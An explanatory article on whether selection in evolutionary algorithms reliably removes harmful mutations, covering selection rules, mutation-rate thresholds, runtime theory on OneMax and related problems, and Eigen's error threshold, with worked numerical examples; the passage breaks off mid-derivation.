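# Whether selection in evolutionary computing reliably rejects harmful mutations

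## How evolutionary search works and what counts as a harmful mutation

Evolutionary computing is a branch of computer science that improves programs, designs and numerical settings by copying them with small changes and keeping the copies that perform best. It borrows from Darwin's account of natural selection. Engineers have used it since the 1960s on problems where they can measure how good a solution is but cannot calculate the best one directly. The process does not need living matter. As Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) put it in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, evolution can happen wherever replication, variation and selection meet. The changes are usually made without regard to whether they will help. Once a solution is reasonably good, most random changes to it do nothing or make it worse, so the method depends on selection to remove the harmful ones.

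### The loop

Eiben and Schoenauer write in *Evolutionary Computing* that one scheme fits every branch of the field. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually generated at random. The programmer must express each candidate in a form the computer can alter, such as a string of bits, a list of numbers or a tree of program instructions. The computer then scores each candidate with a fitness function and ranks the candidates by their scores. In an example from Lehman and colleagues, a walking robot's score might be the distance it covers before it falls.

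Next the computer chooses parents. High-scoring candidates usually have better odds, but in many versions weak ones still have some chance, and the computer may pick the same parent several times. It copies the parents and alters the copies. Mutation changes a single candidate at random, for instance by flipping a few of its bits from 0 to 1 or back. Crossover mixes two candidates. The computer lines up two strings, picks a cut point and swaps the parts on one side of it. Crossing 11110000 with 00001111 in the middle gives 11111111 and 00000000, which are the best and worst possible strings if ones are good. Researchers argued for decades over whether crossover was essential or a nuisance, and Eiben and Schoenauer report general agreement that the answer depends on the problem.

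The computer scores the new copies and then chooses survivors. Each candidate either takes a place in the next generation or disappears for good. The loop repeats until time runs out or the best score stops rising. Eiben and Schoenauer estimate that scoring takes up about 99% of the computation in most real-world problems. They also point out that the fitness function is very often the only part of the algorithm that contains any information about the problem.

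### OneMax by hand

Theorists test these algorithms on a deliberately easy problem called OneMax. A candidate is a string of n bits, and its score is the number of ones:

OneMax(x) = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

The problem is useful because the best string is all ones, so anyone can see which flips help and which hurt. *A Tight Runtime Analysis for the (μ + λ) EA* (2018) describes a generalized version with a hidden target string, where a candidate's score is the number of positions at which it matches the target. The same results hold for both versions, so a "one" can represent any correct part of a design, provided the parts contribute independently.

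Three Greek letters describe most of the algorithms. The number of parents is μ (mu), and the number of offspring per generation is λ (lambda). A (μ+λ) algorithm, "mu plus lambda", pools parents and offspring and keeps the best μ. A (μ,λ) algorithm, "mu comma lambda", discards the parents and keeps the best μ offspring. The expected number of mutations per copy is χ (chi). In the notation of *Improved Runtime Bound for the (μ + 1) EA on BinVal* (2026), each bit of an n-bit string flips independently with probability χ/n. The usual recommendation, which *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2020) traces to the early 1990s, is a flip probability of 1/n, or χ = 1.

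Here is a short run with two parents, two offspring, eight bits and χ = 1, under the plus rule. The starting strings are 10110010, which scores 4, and 01010001, which scores 3. The flips are made up, but all are ordinary at this mutation rate.

| Generation | Parent (score) | Copy (score) | Flips | Fate of the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10110010 (4) | 11110010 (5) | position 2 gains a one | survives |
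| 1 | 01010001 (3) | 01000001 (2) | position 4 loses a one | disappears |
| 2 | 11110010 (5) | 01111010 (5) | position 5 gains a one, position 1 loses a one | survives |
| 2 | 10110010 (4) | 10010010 (3) | position 3 loses a one | disappears |
| 3 | 01111010 (5) | 01111011 (6) | position 8 gains a one | survives |
| 3 | 11110010 (5) | 11110000 (4) | position 7 loses a one | disappears |

In the first generation, the pool contains strings that score 4, 3, 5 and 2. The computer keeps the 5, which has the beneficial flip, and the 4. It discards the 2, which has the harmful flip, and the 3 from which it was copied. This is what people mean when they say that selection weeds out bad mutations.

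On OneMax every single flip changes the score by one, so a mutation can be neutral only if gains and losses cancel. In the second generation, the copy 01111010 has gained a one at position 5 and lost one at position 1, so its score stays at 5. The loss at position 1 is harmful, but it survives because it occurred in the same copy as a useful flip. Selection keeps or deletes whole candidates, so it cannot keep the useful flip and reject the harmful one.

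That loss can spread. After the third generation, the strings in the pool score 6, 5, 5 and 4, and the computer must drop the 4 and one of the 5s. If it breaks the tie at random and drops 11110010, the survivors are 01111010 and 01111011. Both have a zero at position 1, where the best starting string had a one. The whole population now carries the harmful flip, even though the best score never fell. On OneMax the damage is easy to repair, since a later flip at position 1 restores the bit and raises the score.

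The odds also shift as the population improves. A string with k ones out of n gains χ(n − k)/n ones per copy on average and loses χk/n, so the expected change in its score is

χ(1 − 2k/n)

This is zero for a string that is half right and negative for anything better. *A Survey on Recent Progress in the Theory of Evolutionary Algorithms* states more generally that random flips on average move a candidate away from the target, in proportion to the mutation rate. For a string with seven ones out of eight, at χ = 1, a copy improves only if the remaining zero flips and all seven ones stay unchanged, which has a probability of 1/8 × (7/8)⁷, or about 5%. Some 39% of copies score the same as the parent, most of them because nothing flipped, and 56% score worse. Harmful copies therefore outnumber beneficial ones by eleven to one. The search still reaches the top after about twenty further copies on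 average, provided the seven-ones string remains the parent until a copy improves on it.

### Where the methods came from

The idea of evolutionary search predates the computers that made it practical. Koza (2010) recounts in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* that Alan Turing proposed a "genetical or evolutionary search" for intelligent programs in 1948. Three lines of work then developed mostly separately.

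Students at the Technical University of Berlin developed evolution strategies as a procedure for physical experiments. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) dates the decisive trial, which used a jointed plate in turbulent air, to June 1964. It gives the method as two rules: change all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, then keep the new version unless it is worse. Hans-Paul Schwefel later applied this method to a jet nozzle. No simulation of the flow existed, so he assembled real nozzles from conical segments, as TU Dortmund's *Optimization of a Two-Phase Nozzle with an ES* describes, and random changes widened, narrowed, duplicated or removed segments. The best shape was so odd that engineers needed some time to understand why it worked.

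John Holland, at the University of Michigan, developed genetic algorithms by the mid-1960s, with crossover as the main source of progress and mutation as a background supply of variety. His 1992 *Scientific American* article, *Genetic Algorithms*, puts the mutation rate at roughly one symbol in 10,000, which means χ = 0.1 for a string of a thousand bits. His main example is the design of a jet engine turbine with at least 100 variables. An engineer working alone took about eight weeks to reach a satisfactory design. An engineer using a genetic algorithm that started from an expert system's designs took two days to find one with three times the improvements.

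Genetic programming applies Holland's method to computer programs and to designs that a program can build. In 1996 Koza and three colleagues used it to rediscover the ladder layout for electrical filters that George Campbell patented in 1917. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) runs a similar loop on program code, with language models writing the changes.

### Harmful by the score and harmful by the purpose

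A mutation can be harmful in two senses. It is harmful by the score if it lowers the candidate's true expected value on the fitness function in use, and harmful by the purpose if it makes the candidate worse at what its makers want, whatever the score. On OneMax the two senses are the same because the score is the whole of the task. The first definition uses expected value because many scores vary from one trial to the next. For example, a mutation that cuts a robot's average walk from 10 metres to 9.5 is harmful by the score even if the robot covers 11 metres in a lucky trial.

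Holland's article contains an example of the gap, apparently unintentionally. He writes that computer scientists have little trouble weeding out bad programs. His example is a program meant to sort numbers in ascending order, which he says can be tested just by checking that each number in the output is larger than the one before. Suppose that this check is the fitness function and that a mutation reverses the comparison inside the program. Given 7, 2, 5, the program now prints 7, 5, 2. It fails the check and is useless as a sorter, so the mutation is harmful in both senses and selection can readily remove it.

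Suppose a different edit makes the program stop one item early, so that it prints 2, 5 and omits the 7. The program passes because its output is in ascending order. The mutation is neutral by the score, even though the user has lost one of the numbers they wanted sorted.

Taken literally, the check rejects a correct sort of 3, 3, 5, because the second 3 is not larger than the first, but passes a program that silently deletes repeated numbers. Selection would therefore favour the program that deletes data and reject a later mutation that repaired the fault.

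A programmer can easily close this gap by also checking that the output contains the same items as the input. For real software, there is no such short list of things to check. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look back on GenProg, a system that evolved patches for faulty C programs and scored them by running the programs' tests. They write that tests are partial by nature, and that it is always possible to construct a program that satisfies a partial specification but not the full one. One of GenProg's patches closed a security hole in the text-replacement function of the web language PHP, but also disabled the replacement of single characters.

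How much that matters depends on who is using the server. When the GenProg researchers tested the repair on 12,000 historical PHP requests, the share of responses that changed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero. For those users the patch was worthwhile. A site that relied on replacing single characters would have judged the same patch differently, even with the same test results. Harm by the purpose therefore depends on whose purpose is considered, unlike harm by the score.

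Le Goues and colleagues also cite studies in which about 30% of random mutations to source code were non-harmful, judged by the program's observed behaviour. Some of those edits make no difference, but others may change something that nobody observed, and a score based on the same observations cannot distinguish the two. Lehman and colleagues call the underlying mistake a misspecified fitness function, meaning that what an experimenter asks for differs from what they think they are asking for. They found it common enough to make it one of four headings for their 32 anecdotes from digital evolution.

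Turing's 1950 sketch of an evolving machine, which Koza quotes, matched natural selection with the "judgment of the experimenter". A person judging candidates one by one can notice a missing number without having planned to look for it, but an automatic fitness function measures only what its author thought of beforehand. Selection in evolutionary computing therefore responds only to a mutation's effect on the score, and damage to the program's intended purpose affects the outcome only when it also changes the score.

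Even mutations that lower the score can survive under some conditions, as the eight-bit run illustrates. The plus rule is elitist, meaning that it always keeps the best candidate found so far, but if the parents had been discarded, both offspring of the first generation would have survived, including the one that scored 2. Beyer and Schwefel note that a comma rule with as many parents as offspring turns the search into a random walk. The mutation rate also matters, because a long string is copied unchanged about 37% of the time at χ = 1 but only 5% of the time at χ = 3. With a population of two, one coin toss could erase the last good copy of position 1, which is much less likely with a population of two hundred. Noise in the score would make some of the worse copies appear better. Harm that the score doesn't measure is a separate problem, because a sorting check that never counts the items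 will pass a program that loses them, however large the population or strict the selection rule.

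## Selection rules: which variants survive, and when the best is lost

Programmers can make the selection of parents and survivors strict or lenient. Common rules differ greatly in how they treat a slightly worse variant, and several can lose the best candidate in the population by chance.

### What the common rules do with a worse variant

Holland's genetic algorithms used fitness-proportional selection, which gives each candidate a share of the draws equal to its share of the population's total score. If candidate i scores fᵢ in a population of N, each draw picks it with probability

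pᵢ = fᵢ / (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N)

and the computer makes N independent draws to fill the next generation. Suppose that N is 100, that 98 candidates score 50, that one scores 51 and that one scores 49. The best can expect 1.02 copies and the worst 0.98. The best has a 64% chance of leaving at least one copy, and the worst has a 63% chance, so one generation of this selection barely tells them apart.

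The outcome also depends on where the scale starts. If the programmer subtracts 40 from every score, the best candidate has 11 points against an average of 10, and its expected number of copies rises to 1.1 even though the candidates are the same. Late in a run, when all the candidates are good and differ by only a point or two, proportional selection on raw scores is almost random.

Ranking and tournaments remove this dependence because they use only the order of the scores. In linear ranking, the computer sorts the candidates and gives the top one between 1 and 2 expected copies, with the number falling in equal steps down the list. If the top candidate gets 1.5 expected copies, the bottom one gets 0.5. In a binary tournament, the computer draws two candidates at random, copies the better one and repeats this N times. The best candidate wins every tournament it enters, which gives it about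 two copies on average. The worst wins only if the computer draws it against itself.

None of these rules guarantees the best candidate a place. Over N binary tournaments the computer makes 2N draws, and each draw misses the best candidate with probability 1 − 1/N. The chance that all of them miss is

(1 − 1/N)^(2N) ≈ e⁻² ≈ 13.5%

More generally, when the draws are independent, a candidate that expects c copies receives none with a probability of about e⁻ᶜ. A candidate that is only slightly better than average under proportional selection has a c barely above 1, so it vanishes about 37% of the time. Mutation plays no part in either figure. For the population of 100 described above, the exact numbers are:

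| Rule | Expected copies of the best | Expected copies of the worst | Chance that the best leaves no copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-proportional | 1.02 | 0.98 | 36% |
| Linear ranking, top place worth 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 22% |
| Tournament of two | 1.99 | 0.01 | 13% |
| Tournament of five | 4.9 | practically 0 | 0.7% |

Some programs replace the independent draws with evenly spaced ones, which guarantees a copy to any candidate whose expected number of copies is at least one. Mutation can still damage that copy. At the usual mutation rate only 37% of copies stay unchanged, so under binary tournaments the best candidate has a 48% chance of leaving no unchanged copy.

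These risks apply to a candidate that exists only once, as every new improvement does at first. If the population of 100 held ten copies of the best string, the chance that binary tournaments missed all ten would be below one in a billion. Doerr (2021) makes the same distinction in *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima?*, drawing on a body of theory that Per Kristian Lehre began. When selection is strong and the population is large enough, an algorithm that can lose its best candidate behaves like an elitist one, except just after it finds an improvement. It may then lose the improvement and have to find it again, which slows the search by a constant factor.

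Plus and comma selection are deterministic once the offspring have been scored. Under the plus rule, a worse variant survives only while fewer than μ candidates in the pool score better. Under the comma rule, if all the offspring score below their parents, the best of those offspring still become the next parents.

The Metropolis algorithm is less likely to accept a mutation the more it lowers the score. The computer flips one random bit and keeps the new string if it scores at least as well as the old one. If the new string scores Δ points less, the computer still accepts it with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that the programmer chooses (Doerr, 2021, *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*). At T = 1, it accepts a one-point loss 37% of the time and a five-point loss 0.7% of the time.

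### Why the canonical genetic algorithm never settles

Rudolph proved in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994) that a genetic algorithm with proportional selection, crossover and a fixed mutation rate does not converge to the best solution, whatever the problem. Converging here means that the probability that the current population contains an optimal string tends to one as the run continues.

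The proof treats the whole population as a single state. The next population depends only on the present one, so the run is a Markov chain. Mutation can turn any string of length l into any other. If the two differ in H places and each bit flips with probability p, the chance is p^H (1 − p)^(l−H), which may be tiny but is never zero. Selection can then draw each member exactly once, leaving the population unchanged. Any population can therefore follow any other within one generation. A finite chain with this property settles into a fixed long-run distribution in which every state has a positive probability, including states that contain no optimal string.

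In a population of two one-bit strings, let a 1 score 2 and a 0 score 1, and let each bit flip with probability 0.1. Crossover has no effect on strings this short. In the long run, the population has two ones in 65% of generations, one of each in 11% and two zeros in 23%. The algorithm therefore lacks the best string nearly a quarter of the time, even though that string is as easy to find as any could be. In the general case, according to Rudolph, the population will lose and find the optimum infinitely often.

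His remedy is to add one slot to the population that crossover, mutation and selection never touch. Whenever the population contains a better string than the one in the slot, the computer copies it there. Once the slot holds an optimal string, it stays there. From every other state there is a positive chance of reaching the optimum, so the probability that the slot still holds an inferior string shrinks to zero. The proof works whether the computer updates the slot before or after selection.

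This slot only records the best candidate found so far, so that the programmer doesn't lose it. Rudolph distinguishes such a record from elitist selection, under which the best candidate also keeps producing offspring. Those offspring change the course of the search, which helps on some problems and hurts on others. A record needs almost no extra memory or computation, and a programmer can add one to any selection rule in this section.

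The theorem still holds under several other changes to the algorithm. Rudolph cites work showing that varying the mutation rate over time does not help by itself. He left open whether rescaling the scores before proportional selection would help. *Linear analysis of genetic algorithms* covers the usual rescaling methods and shows that algorithms that use them also fail to converge to populations made up only of optimal members, as long as the mutation rate stays above some fixed minimum.

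Rudolph did not think convergence had much practical value. Every string in a finite set can be checked in finite time, so an algorithm that is certain to succeed eventually may be no better than checking them all. He also noted that the canonical algorithm was originally meant to divide trials sensibly between options whose rewards might change. The success of a search with a deadline depends on how often the algorithm loses its best candidate compared with how often it improves on it.

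### How many offspring a comma rule needs

Theorists have worked out that comparison exactly for one simple algorithm. The (1,λ) algorithm applies the comma rule with a single parent, so the best of the λ copies always takes over. On OneMax at the usual mutation rate, each copy is identical to its parent with a probability of about 1/e. The chance that none of the λ copies is identical is therefore about

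((e − 1)/e)^λ ≈ 0.632^λ

Near the optimum, nearly every changed copy is worse, so the formula gives roughly the chance that the search moves to a worse solution in a given generation. *Self-Adjusting Population Sizes for Non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms* (Hevia Fajardo and Sudholt, 2021) calls this a fallback and proves that the formula is an upper bound on its probability.

The chance of gaining ground near the top is also small. When one bit is still wrong, a copy fixes it and changes nothing else with a probability of about 1/(en). For the search to make headway, fallbacks must be rarer than such repairs, which means that 0.632^λ has to fall to about 1/n. Solving for λ gives the threshold

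λ = log n to the base e/(e − 1) ≈ 2.18 ln n

For n = 100 this is about 10 offspring. The last column below gives the chance that a parent with 99 ones produces the perfect string in one generation.

| Offspring (n = 100) | Chance that no copy is exact | Chance of fixing the last bit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 1% | 3.6% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 7.1% |

With five offspring, a search at 99 ones falls to a lower count about five times for every time it reaches 100. With ten, it reaches 100 about four times for every time it falls.

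A string of 100 bits is short enough for the search to reach the optimum in either case. From the chances of gain and loss at each score, I calculate that it takes about 10,000 scored copies with five offspring and about 1,500 with ten.

The same calculation for 1,000 bits and five offspring gives more than 10¹⁸ generations. The search hovers about 44 bits short of the optimum, where gains and losses balance, and can reach the optimum only through a very long run of luck.

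Jens Jägersküpper and Tobias Storch first proved in 2007 that such a switch exists. By Doerr's account, they showed that the algorithm fails when the number of offspring, λ, is below (1/14) ln n and succeeds when it is above 3 ln n. For n = 100 those limits are 0.3 and 14, so the lower one ruled out no possible value of λ. Rowe and Sudholt (2014), in *The choice of the offspring population size in the (1,λ) evolutionary algorithm*, located the threshold at 2.18 ln n. The runtime is polynomial in n above the threshold and exponential once λ is a fixed percentage below it. In *Exponential Upper Bounds*, Doerr shows that when λ is a fraction ε below the threshold, the runtime is at most exp(O(n^ε)), which for small ε is far less than the time needed to try all 2ⁿ strings.

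The threshold also depends on how far a loss sets the search back. Rowe and Sudholt found that it is twice as high, or about 20 offspring for n = 100, on LeadingOnes, a test problem that counts only the ones before the first zero. On this problem, a single bad flip near the start of the string can erase most of the score, so the search can tolerate fewer losses.

Programmers rarely know the threshold for a real problem, so an obvious response is to let the algorithm adjust λ as it runs. Hevia Fajardo and Sudholt studied a rule that divides λ by a factor F after every generation with an improvement and multiplies it by F^(1/s) after every generation without one. Under this rule, λ stays level when one generation in s + 1 brings an improvement. They proved that the algorithm solves OneMax in O(n log n) evaluations if s is below 1, which is as fast as any algorithm of its kind can be, and that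 it needs exponential time if s is 18 or more. In their experiments, the change from fast to slow came at an s of about 3.4. The best-known setting, the "one-fifth rule" from evolution strategies, has s = 4, which is in the slow range.

The failure begins in the easy part of the run, far from the optimum, where improvements are common. The rule therefore keeps cutting λ until too few offspring remain to guard against fallbacks. The search then stalls at a distance from the optimum where improvements are still frequent enough to keep λ small. So a high success rate is a poor sign that selection is strict enough, because it can occur alongside frequent losses.

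### Harmful mutations as stepping stones

OneMax rewards every correct bit separately, so rejecting a harmful flip never prevents a later improvement, but in most programs the parts interact. Covert (2010), in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, tested how evolution would proceed if no harmful mutation could enter the population. He used Avida, where small self-copying programs compete for processor time. Each program had 50 instructions and a 25% chance of one changed instruction whenever it divided. Programs received extra processor time for performing any of nine logical operations, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied a program's allowance by 32. Every treatment had 50 populations of up to 10,000 programs, which evolved for about 45,000 generations.

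Before a mutated offspring entered the population, the system ran it on a test processor and compared its replication rate with its parent's. One treatment undid every harmful mutation. That lowers the overall mutation rate, which could itself slow evolution, so a second treatment redrew each harmful mutation until the result was not harmful. Redrawing produces more lethal mutations, so a third treatment excluded those as well. Two further treatments allowed harmful mutations that reduced fitness by less than 1%.

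The unrestricted populations ended with significantly higher median fitness than those in any of the five treatments. Excluding only lethal mutations made no significant difference, which suggests that the act of excluding mutations did not itself lower fitness. When Covert excluded both neutral and harmful mutations, the populations hardly adapted. Harmful mutations were helpful but not essential, because every treatment that excluded only harmful mutations had at least one population that matched the fittest unrestricted one.

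Covert then traced the ancestors of the winning programs. Of the mutations that had reduced fitness by more than 1% when they arose, only those that a later mutation had made beneficial were still present in the winners of the unrestricted runs. Biologists call this sign epistasis, where a change is harmful in one genetic setting and useful in another. In one lineage, an earlier mutation had shortened the program's copying loop. It made the program slightly faster and spread widely, but it also made EQU difficult or perhaps impossible to evolve. A mutation that was harmful when it arose replaced this shortcut, and the lineage went on to evolve EQU.

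The main finding of *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) was that some harmful mutations had carried the unrestricted populations across fitness valleys they could not otherwise have crossed. In a blog post, Covert called these events extremely rare and wrote that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will turn out to be lucky. A programmer therefore cannot design a filter that admits only the useful ones. Keeping the occasional stepping stone means tolerating, for a while, many mutations that never become useful.

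Covert's filter was much stricter than elitism. It compared each offspring with its own parent and removed it for any loss of fitness, whereas plus selection compares it with the whole pool and keeps it if it beats enough of the others. In a large and varied population, an offspring can be worse than its parent and still survive. The experiment is evidence against rejecting every harmful mutation at birth, but not against keeping the best program found. Rudolph's record could have been kept in every unrestricted run.

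Mutations that leave the score unchanged can matter as much. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, simulated a model by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in which a logical rule evolves towards a hidden target rule. The score measures how well the two rules agree on 1,000 random inputs, from −1 to 1. In each generation, the computer tests a set of slightly altered rules and picks one that improves the score by at least 0.01. If there is none, it picks one that scores within 0.01 of the current rule. Fidalgo and Ye call these changes neutral, although they can be slightly harmful. In a second version, they removed this fallback, so the run stopped when no altered rule improved the score enough.

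The difference was largest for majority functions, which return "true" when at least half of the inputs are true. With neutral moves, 60% of runs succeeded even at 50 inputs. Without them, 60% succeeded at 10 inputs and none at 20 or more. A majority rule can be wrong in several places, and correcting one of them may not change the score measurably. A search that accepts only measurable improvements then gets stuck.

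The restricted version had only five runs per setting, so a 60% success rate means three successful runs. One result was in the opposite direction, for "or" rules whose inputs may be negated. With 10 inputs, their success rate was 40% with neutral moves and 80% without. Five runs are too few to tell whether that difference is due to chance. The majority functions' drop to no successes at 20, 30 and 50 inputs is harder to attribute to chance.

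### Comma selection and local optima

A local optimum is a candidate that no small change can improve, although a better one exists further away. Elitist algorithms with a single parent can get stuck there. Comma selection appears to offer a way out because it lets the search move to a worse candidate, and practitioners who optimise continuous parameters tend to favour it. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) describes a software framework for a widely used family of evolution strategies, in which comma selection is the default and plus selection is an option. The reason given is that non-elitist selection explores more, while elitism improves convergence close to a solution.

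Jägersküpper and Storch built a problem, called Cliff, on which the comma rule outperforms the plus rule. With 99 bits, the score equals the number of ones up to 65. It drops to 33 at 66 ones, then climbs to 66 for the perfect string. A (1+λ) algorithm that reaches 65 ones can improve only by correcting at least 33 of the 34 remaining bits in a single copy. The (1,λ) algorithm can get past the drop when all its offspring happen to have 66 or more ones, and can then climb towards the perfect string. Doerr quotes bounds showing that with 5 ln n offspring the comma algorithm needs at most on the order of n²⁵ evaluations, while the plus algorithm almost certainly needs at least n^(n/4).

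For n = 1,000 those figures are 10⁷⁵ and 10⁷⁵⁰. For n = 100 they are both 10⁵⁰, while random guessing would take about 10³⁰ attempts. The comma rule's guarantee on Cliff applies to very long strings, for which the search would take too long for anyone to run.

Doerr's own theorem concerns a different obstacle, the jump function. *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms* (Opris and Antipov, 2026) defines it so that the score rises with the number of ones until only k zeros remain, then falls with each additional one until the string is all ones, which scores highest. With ten bits and k = 3, strings with seven ones score 10, strings with eight score 2, strings with nine score 1 and the all-ones string scores 13. An elitist algorithm that relies on mutation has to flip the last three zeros together. With 100 bits, that happens about once in 2.7 million copies.

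Doerr proved that the (μ,λ) algorithm is no faster than the (μ+λ) algorithm on these functions, apart from minor terms, for all reasonable settings. Inside the valley, scores rise back towards the edge. When a parent has stepped down, some of its offspring step back up and outscore any that go further in, so selection reverses the loss before the search can benefit from it. Weakening selection does not help either, because the (μ,λ) algorithm cannot keep good strings at all when λ falls below about e times μ.

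On Cliff, a third of the single-bit flips from the edge lead to a slope that runs all the way to the optimum, while on a jump function, climbing from almost anywhere leads back to the trap. Doerr suspects that hard practical problems are more like jump functions, but he leaves that judgement to the reader and does not advise against comma selection in general. His result does show that allowing an algorithm to accept losses is not enough to get it across a valley. In Covert's populations, a second mutation soon turned the loss into a gain, but a jump function with a wide valley has no such early reward.

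Elitist algorithms can also get across the valley by using variety among equally good candidates. Opris and Antipov analysed an algorithm that always keeps its best string and often applies crossover to the two parents that differ most. Suppose that two strings at the edge of the valley each lack three ones, in different places, so they differ at six positions. If crossover takes each bit from either parent with equal probability, it picks the correct bit at all six with probability 1/64, compared with one in 2.7 million for mutation. Opris and Antipov proved that, with a suitable population size, their algorithm needs O(k4ᵏ n log n) evaluations on average, whereas algorithms that use only mutation need about nᵏ. The strings at the edge all have the same score, so the algorithm can develop this variety through neutral changes and never has to replace a better string with a worse one.

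The better-supported argument for discarding parents comes from algorithms that evolve their own mutation rate. In *Runtime Analysis for Self-adaptive Mutation Rates*, Doerr, Witt and Yang (2018) attached a mutation rate to each candidate and let the rate mutate along with the string. The score depends only on the string, so a candidate can score high while carrying a destructively high rate. Nearly all its offspring are worse, and an elitist algorithm rejects them. The rate can change only when an offspring replaces its parent, so the search keeps the bad rate and can take exponential time even on OneMax. The comma version discards the parent after one generation and, with a large enough multiple of ln n offspring, solves OneMax as fast as any comparable algorithm can.

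## Mutation rate: when errors arrive faster than selection removes them

An algorithm that discards its parents can keep its best string only by copying it, and mutation introduces errors into many of the copies. The string dies out if too few copies are exact, which depends on how many copies selection gives it and what share of them mutation leaves unchanged.

### The copying condition

Suppose that selection gives the best candidate α (alpha) copies per generation on average. With χ expected flips per copy, a long string comes through unchanged with a probability of about e^(−χ), so the expected number of exact copies in the next generation is

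α · e^(−χ)

Near the optimum, other strings almost never mutate into the best one, so they rarely replace the copies that mutation spoils. The best string therefore persists only if each copy leaves more than one unmutated offspring on average, which requires χ to be below the natural logarithm of α.

At the usual mutation rate of χ = 1, a binary tournament gives the best string two copies on average, but mutation leaves an average of only 2/e, or 0.74, exact copies. In a very large population, a hundred copies of the best string would fall to about five in ten generations. Tournaments of three leave an average of 3/e, or 1.10, exact copies, so the best string spreads.

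| Rule | Copies of the best (α) | Highest χ at which the best type lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear ranking, top place worth 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Tournament of two | 2 | 0.69 |
| Tournament of three | 3 | 1.10 |
| Tournament of five | 5 | 1.61 |
| Comma rule, seven offspring per parent | 7 | 1.95 |

Dang and Lehre (2016) give the general theorem in *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations*. It covers algorithms that draw each parent independently and use mutation without crossover. It applies to any problem with a single best string, provided that the starting population differs from that string in a fixed fraction of its bits. If χ exceeds ln α by any fixed amount, the time needed to find the string almost certainly grows exponentially with n. These algorithms therefore fail on long strings when they combine the textbook mutation rate with the simplest tournament, even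 on OneMax.

Mixing a safe rate with a high one can also fail, because the expected number of exact copies depends on the average of e^(−χ), the chance that a copy is exact. Suppose an algorithm with binary tournaments makes half its copies at χ = 0.395 and half at χ = 1.13. The chances of an exact copy are 67% and 32%, so the best string gets 2 × 0.498 = 0.997 exact copies, just short of one. The lower rate alone would give it 1.35. Dang and Lehre proved that self-adaptive rates, like those in the algorithm of Doerr, Witt and Yang, can solve this problem on LeadingOnes if candidates switch rates rarely enough.

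### Parents and offspring under the comma rule

With μ parents and λ offspring, each parent gets λ/μ offspring on average. At χ = 1 the copying condition becomes λ > eμ. With ten parents, 20 offspring include an average of 0.74 exact copies of the best string and 30 offspring include 1.10, the same figures as for tournaments of two and three.

Antipov, Doerr and Yang (2019), in *The Efficiency Threshold for the Offspring Population Size of the (μ,λ) EA*, summarise what theorists had proved about this threshold on OneMax. The runtime is exponential if λ is a fixed percentage below eμ. It is polynomial, on the order of nλ log λ evaluations, if λ is a fixed percentage above eμ and at least a large enough multiple of ln n. The ln n condition is needed because, with few parents, one unlucky generation can wipe out every exact copy even when the average is above one. This is why the (1,λ) algorithm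 needs about 2.18 ln n offspring rather than just three.

At the threshold, the outcome depends on the population size, μ. The number of best strings drifts at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, and reaches zero after roughly μ generations. Antipov and colleagues proved that if μ is clearly smaller than the square root of n, the best strings usually die out before one of them improves, and the runtime is more than polynomial. If μ is at least n^(2/3) ln⁴ n, a few better strings appear before the best strings die out. The better strings may also die out, but many of their damaged copies land one level down and replenish the strings there. For n = 1,000, this bound is about 228,000 parents, so the guarantee is of little practical use, and it is better to stay well above the threshold.

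Staying well above that level gives up the comma rule's main attraction, the chance to leave a local optimum. Antipov and colleagues point out that exact copies of the parents then almost always fill the next generation, leaving no room for inferior offspring.

### Eigen's error threshold

The chemist Manfred Eigen found the same condition in 1971 while studying how the first self-copying molecules could have kept their genetic information. Solé and De Domenico (2025), in *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life*, derive it for a population in which one "master" sequence copies itself a times as fast as every other sequence. If Q is the chance that a copy is exact, the master's share of the population settles at

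(aQ − 1)/(a − 1)

and it disappears altogether once aQ falls to 1. A master that copies itself ten times as fast as its rivals makes up 44% of the population when half its copies are exact. When only a tenth are exact, its share is zero. Selection still favours the master as strongly as before, but the population drifts through the possible sequences as if selection were absent.

For a sequence of n symbols with an error rate of p per symbol, Q is about e^(−pn), so the master survives only if p is below (ln a)/n. With a tenfold advantage (a = 10), the limit is 0.23% per symbol for a sequence of 1,000 symbols and 0.023% for one of 10,000. A hundredfold advantage only doubles these limits, because they depend on the logarithm of the advantage. Solé and De Domenico report that mutation rates in RNA viruses fall in inverse proportion to genome length.

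The complete loss of information depends on the assumption that every sequence except the master is equally poor. Solé and De Domenico note that on a landscape with many peaks, a population above the threshold may move to another peak or spread over a varied set of sequences. On OneMax and LeadingOnes, selection still favors partly correct strings over worse ones, so the population stalls at an intermediate fitness.

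### Elitism when the score keeps changing

Plus selection does not depend on the copying condition because the parent stays in the population unchanged. When the score adds a fixed positive amount for each correct bit, the simplest elitist algorithm, with one parent and one copy per generation, reaches the optimum in polynomial time at any constant χ.

That protection weakens if the bits' weights change. In *The (1+1)-EA in Dynamic Environments*, Hasebe, Lengler and Ravi (2026) studied this algorithm with new weights in every generation. A one is always better than a zero, so the all-ones string always scores highest, but the relative importance of the positions varies.

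In the harsher of their two versions, the computer shuffles the weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on among the positions before each comparison. Each weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, so whichever flipped bit has the largest weight decides the comparison alone. Take a copy near the optimum with k flips, one of which is a gain. The algorithm accepts it with probability 1/k, and the number of ones then changes by 2 − k. With three flips, it accepts a net loss of one bit a third of the time. Averaged over all values of k, gains and losses cancel when

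χ = 2(1 − e^(−χ))

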